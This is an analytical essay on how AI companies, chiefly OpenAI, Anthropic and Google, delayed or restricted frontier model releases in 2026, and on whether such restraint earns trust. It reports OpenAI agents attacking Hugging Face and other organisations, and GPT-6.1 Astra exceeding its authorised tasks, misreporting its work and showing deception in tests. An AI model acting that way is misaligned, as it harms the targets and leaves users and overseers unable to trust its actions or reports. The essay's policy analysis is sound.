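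That same month, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that governs these decisions. The framework says the company will not deploy a model whose dangerous capabilities reach a level it calls "High" until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends which safeguards are needed, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. One of the framework's aims is to build trust by consulting experts inside and outside the company.

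In the update, OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

A sensible argument for this clause is that criminals who can already get dangerous help from a rival's model gain less from a second model with the same abilities, while OpenAI's ordinary customers would still face all of its restrictions. But a second model could add to the risk if it were easier to use, reached more people or succeeded where the first one fails. If every company adopted such a clause, the least careful one could also lower the standard for all of them, even if each remained more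 careful than the company it was responding to. The promise to announce any change is important because it lets outsiders judge whether the reason was good enough.

By contrast, TechSpot reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing its AI development after its own agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other organisations. The company was also slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused work on training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI described its original framework, written mostly in 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

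In September, OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. By November, OpenAI was saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The document sets out different protections for each stage: isolation during research, testing and close monitoring when OpenAI's own staff begin to use a model, and added defences against misuse when the public gets access.

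So competition doesn't always push companies to release as fast as they can, at least after a serious incident. But safety may not have been the only reason for slowing down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that can't serve all its existing customers loses less by postponing its next product. To separate the two explanations, outsiders would need to know when each model was ready, the results of its safety tests, and whether OpenAI had the capacity to offer it.

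Siddiqui also reported that Sam Altman had talked with staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. Each company may be willing to test for another month only if its rivals do the same. A legal requirement like the one Guerreiro and colleagues propose would remove much of the disadvantage of testing longer, provided it also applied to foreign competitors.

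Even a company with plenty of time would find it hard to know when it had tested enough. OpenAI acknowledged that its proposed safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Good results from earlier models provide limited reassurance about a new model that can do things none of them could.

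### Polls on speed and safety

When pollsters ask Americans to choose between speed and safety in AI, large majorities choose safety. Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. In an Axios Harris poll the same year, 77% wanted companies to take their time and get AI right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. These results fit Pew's finding that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly.

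Such questions make caution seem to require little sacrifice. A "breakthrough" is abstract, and a respondent may not imagine a particular medical treatment arriving a year late. No company can promise "getting it right the first time" either, since even a long test will miss some rare failures. The polls show that people think safety should come before speed when the two conflict, but not how long they would wait for how much extra safety.

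The Gallup question was also about government rules, and the Axios Harris question was about how companies develop AI. Someone could support strict rules for the industry and still want to try a new chatbot the day it comes out, especially if they use it for tasks where mistakes don't matter.

A more useful poll would describe a specific delay and a specific benefit. It could ask whether people would wait three months for a new chatbot version if the extra testing cut dangerous answers from ten in a million conversations to one. Researchers could randomly vary the delay and error rates across respondents to estimate how much waiting people would accept for a given improvement in safety. They could also ask the same question about a medical assistant and a tool for writing emails, since people may reasonably want much more testing for the medical assistant.

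## Does holding a model back from the public gain trust?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI companies should put safety before speed, so a company might expect to gain trust by holding back a powerful model. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restricted or cancelled the release of four leading models. Experts generally approved, but some wanted independent checks on such decisions. The US government also took more control over releases. Nearly all the reactions described here come from experts, journalists and the companies themselves, so they do not show whether the wider public came to trust the companies more.

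### Four models held back in 2026

| Model | Date | First users | Who decided | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early April | About 50 organisations | Anthropic | To give defenders time to fix software flaws | About 150 more organisations in June; later Mythos models for vetted users only |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 companies | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Cybersecurity | Government lifted its restrictions by 8 July |
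| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | No customers | OpenAI | The model fell short in alignment tests | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Vetted cybersecurity experts | Google | To prevent misuse by hackers | Developers and paying subscribers from 13 October |

Anthropic said AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It therefore offered Mythos Preview only to organisations that could use it for defence. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme began with 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) reported that all customers would get models of similar ability within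 weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas, and kept the more permissive Mythos 5 for vetted partners. In June the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using either model, which in effect forced Anthropic to suspend both for everyone. About two weeks later, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned within days.

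The government intervened earlier with GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. According to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026), Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI put it more mildly in public, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were taking part. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

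OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about its alignment, meaning how well it does what its developers and users intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what work it had done. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception in internal tests than its predecessor.

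Two days after OpenAI confirmed that decision, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being. It voluntarily gave the US government early access. Google said paying API customers and Ultra subscribers would be next but gave no date for a general launch, as Kanchwala noted in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. The general launch came 13 days after the announcement.

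### How governments, customers and experts reacted

Anthropic's caution in April did not persuade the US government to leave the next release to the company. It may have had the opposite effect, because officials who believed Anthropic's warning had a reason to step in. The government lifted its restrictions on GPT-5.6 after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model. OpenAI also sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Direct inspection seems to have reassured officials more than public restraint did, though they may also have wanted an American product to reach the market.

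Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that many partners with access to Mythos Preview used it to write patches and to check software before release. This is evidence of adoption, but it comes from the seller, and the partners shared up to $100 million in free use. Relying on the model was also fairly low-risk for them, because their own experts could check a suspected flaw before acting on it.

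OpenAI argued that government approval kept the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying so, but a small security firm outside the preview could fairly make the same complaint. Foreign customers had another reason to worry after June, when a US government order cut off models they had been using. A German hospital might consider Anthropic careful and still decide not to build an essential service on its models.

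Simon Willison, an independent researcher and programmer who writes about AI, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that restricting Mythos to security researchers "sounds necessary". The Science Media Centre, a British press office that collects scientists' comments for journalists, asked several academics about OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. In its *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called the decision "great news" but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits, and complained that the more AI companies talk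 about slowing down, "the less change we see".

Barez and Newman-Griffis approved of OpenAI's decision to shelve the model but did not accept that the company should be the one to make it. They may have thought slightly better of its intentions while remaining unwilling to depend on them. Polling people only on whether the decision was right would not show this distinction.

Rivals sometimes copied one another's caution and sometimes rejected it. Google's limited release of Argon resembled Anthropic's of Mythos Preview. In August, however, OpenAI paused some of its work on models a few days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Customers could have read Anthropic's position as confidence based on better safeguards or as reluctance to lose time, and the two companies'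 statements did little to help them decide.

The polls on safety and concern discussed earlier are a poor guide to the public's reaction because they covered AI in general, not any of these decisions. A survey experiment would be more useful. Researchers could randomly assign people to be told that a company had released a model after testing it, held it back for two months, or held it back and let outsiders publish the test results. They could then ask everyone how much they trusted the company and, separately, how worried they were about AI, since a warning might well raise both.

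### When is restraint a convincing signal?

On a favourable interpretation, a company that holds back a model is giving up money to prevent harm, which shows that it means what it says about safety. Economists call this a costly signal. The signal is credible only if a company that didn't care about safety would find it too expensive to imitate.

Suppose delaying a model's release costs a company £60 million in sales, and a reputation for caution brings in £50 million of business later. A company that cares only about money will release the model immediately, because waiting would leave it £10 million worse off. A company that values the harm it would prevent at £30 million will wait, because by its own valuation it gains £20 million. Customers who see a delay can then infer which kind of company it is. But if the delay costs only £20 million, both companies will wait, and customers can't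 use the delay to tell them apart.

GPT-5.6 fails this test because OpenAI restricted it at the government's request and said it disliked the arrangement. OpenAI's cooperation may reflect its relationship with Washington, but it is weak evidence of what the company would have done on its own.

Google held the model back voluntarily, but doing so probably cost it little revenue. It lost at most 13 days of sales to the general public, and the model would then be on sale for months. Google also halved Argon's price from launch until 30 November, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), so it was evidently willing to give up some early revenue to win customers.

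Anthropic gave up more. When it announced Mythos Preview, it had no stated plan to sell the model commercially, and about two months passed before it promised the public anything similar. The $100 million in credits is harder to value because Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview itself, at $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for the current version. At those prices the same amount of use would cost $32 million, and the computing power presumably costs Anthropic less than it charges. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

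Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the most expensive of the four decisions. OpenAI gave up a planned product just before its annual developer conference, and publicly admitted faults that would worry any business thinking of letting the model work unsupervised. However, it still had the earlier GPT-6 Astra to sell, and already lacked enough computing capacity to serve its customers. A model that exceeded its instructions might also have angered customers and lost OpenAI more money than it earned. Outsiders can't tell how much the company sacrificed without knowing what it expected the launch to bring in.

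### Warnings as advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also saying that the model is very powerful. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity in this way with GPT-2, and parts of the Mythos launch invite the same suspicion. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company also published a 244-page description of the model's abilities and tests, the first time it had done this for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic expanded access one day after announcing plans to become a public company. By June, Mythos Preview was famous enough that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 as able to compete with it on a hacking benchmark while producing only a third as much output.

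Anthropic's later conduct is evidence that the warning was more than advertising. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic still reserves Mythos for vetted security teams and life scientists and gives the public Fable, which has stronger safeguards. If it had exaggerated the danger to attract attention, it could have dropped the vetting once it had that attention. Exclusivity may have commercial value too, but turning away paying customers for eight months is an expensive way to advertise. A sincere warning can also be good publicity, so both explanations could be true.

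The case of Argon is less flattering to Google. Google says its early-access scheme, the Fairwind Program, is meant to give defenders such as governments, hospitals and telecoms companies a head start. But a 13-day head start helps only with flaws that they can find and repair in that time, or at least before an attacker exploits them. Anthropic had already said in June that the delay no longer came from finding flaws, but from verifying them, reporting them and installing the repairs. So either Google expected Argon's safeguards to be the main barrier to hackers, in which case "withheld" made the delay sound more important than it was, or it released the model before many defenders could have finished their repairs.

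Google said Argon would refuse requests to write malicious code. Oberoi (2026) cautioned in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* that these were the company's own claims and test results. General release at least lets outside researchers test those claims, which they couldn't do while only Google's chosen partners had the model.

The advertising explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra worst, because OpenAI criticized its own model, saying that it sometimes went beyond its instructions and described its work poorly. OpenAI may have gained a reputation for high standards, but it could have quietly moved the launch date without mentioning these flaws. The decision to hold the model back became public on the day the Wall Street Journal reported it, so it isn't clear how much OpenAI would have disclosed without the newspaper's report.

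### Who benefits from early access?

Any limited preview favours the users who get access first, and whether this is unfair depends partly on what they do with the model. If the Linux Foundation uses Mythos Preview to repair widely shared software, everyone who runs that software is safer. If JPMorganChase uses it to repair its own systems, the benefits go mainly to the bank and its customers, and a smaller bank without access stays exposed for longer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also sell access to the model through their cloud services.

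Anthropic named its launch partners, so outsiders could at least debate the choice. OpenAI did not disclose the names of the 20 or so companies in the GPT-5.6 preview, or even what kinds of organisations they were. TechSpot noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that the rules for approving them were also unclear. A company that was left out could not tell whether it had failed a security check, had never been considered or lacked political connections in Washington. Officials may still have chosen sensibly, and may have had security reasons for keeping the list private.

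Anthropic has since moved towards open applications. Security teams and life scientists can apply to its verification programmes, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies. When it released Argon, Google promised to extend Fairwind to hundreds more partners. These changes make early access fairer, as long as applicants know the criteria and can challenge a refusal.

Choosing only trustworthy users also limits what a company can learn. The 20 trusted companies in the GPT-5.6 preview could help OpenAI find out whether the model's safeguards would block legitimate work, but not how criminals would attack it. To test for misuse, OpenAI relied on hired experts and more than 700,000 GPU hours (computing time on specialised chips) of automated attacks. It later reported that, in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra was significantly more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's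 safeguards) than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. GPT-5.6 could evidently have been more resistant when it left its preview, but this doesn't show that anyone exploited the weakness.

Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with its successor would test more directly whether waiting made a difference. OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). If OpenAI used the time to fix the earlier model's problems, the new model should stay within its authorised tasks more reliably and report its actions more honestly. Repeating the old tests would not be enough, because a developer can train a model to pass the tests that exposed a problem without removing the cause, as Barez pointed out. Independent researchers would need to try both models on new tasks, which requires OpenAI to give them access to GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it decided not to sell.

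### A neutral staged release board

One proposal is a neutral staged release board, outside the AI companies, that would decide when a developer could widen access. A developer would submit its model with a plan for each stage. The board would agree in advance which results would allow the next stage to begin and which would stop it, arrange the testing, and publish the reasons for its decisions. It would also set the rules for choosing the first users and hear complaints from those refused access.

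If a board could order a company to delay a release, the company's agreement to be bound by the board might be evidence of good faith, though the delay itself would not be. A company that expected to fail the board's review would be reluctant to hand over the decision, whereas any company can announce a voluntary delay and end it when it likes.

Making the board neutral would be difficult. The US government has the power to stop a release, but it approved federal agencies as users of Mythos 5 while private customers were waiting, so it was both deciding who got the model and using it. A board funded by the developers might hesitate to upset them. Barez also worried that companies could use outside evaluation to shape regulation in their own favour. Fixed funding, published conflicts of interest and members from several countries would help, but the people who best understand these models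 often work for the companies that make them, or hope to.

A board would also need legal authority, or contracts that developers couldn't easily leave. Without either, it would have more influence over careful companies than over reckless ones. Like any regulator, even a powerful board would sometimes hold back useful models.

### What an audit would have to disclose

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, relies on auditors. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* describes it as a voluntary pledge by companies to police the risks of their own systems. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors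 by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The auditors are therefore due to be in place a month before the standards. A more serious concern is that an auditor of internal controls, a company's procedures for managing risk, can truthfully report that the company followed weak procedures perfectly. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors may also prefer lenient ones, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

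An ordinary user would need facts about the product. Suppose OpenAI offered an agent that could read and answer a customer's email. "The model met our safety standard" would give the customer almost no basis for judging it. It would be more useful for OpenAI to report that in 3,000 realistic tasks the agent exceeded its instructions six times, and in two of those cases failed to mention it. Someone who gave it 20 similar tasks a day could then expect it to exceed its instructions about once every 25 days, and to do so without mentioning it about once every 75 days. That might be tolerable for sorting newsletters but not for paying invoices.

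The report would have to identify the exact version tested, because an update can make the results outdated. It would also have to explain how the auditors chose the tasks, whether they tested the model with its normal safeguards on, and which languages and uses they left out. If the company set a pass mark, readers should know what it was and whether anyone changed it after seeing the results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which is a good start. Readers of any such report also need to know who selected and paid the testers, what the company refused to show them, and whether it could edit their conclusions.

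Auditors can't publish everything, because detailed instructions for a working jailbreak would help criminals and some evidence will include customers' private data. But they can publish how many attacks succeeded and how serious the results were, and give the details to the company and a regulator. They should also disclose any advice the company rejected, since a user deciding whether to depend on a model has good reason to care that its auditors wanted to delay it.
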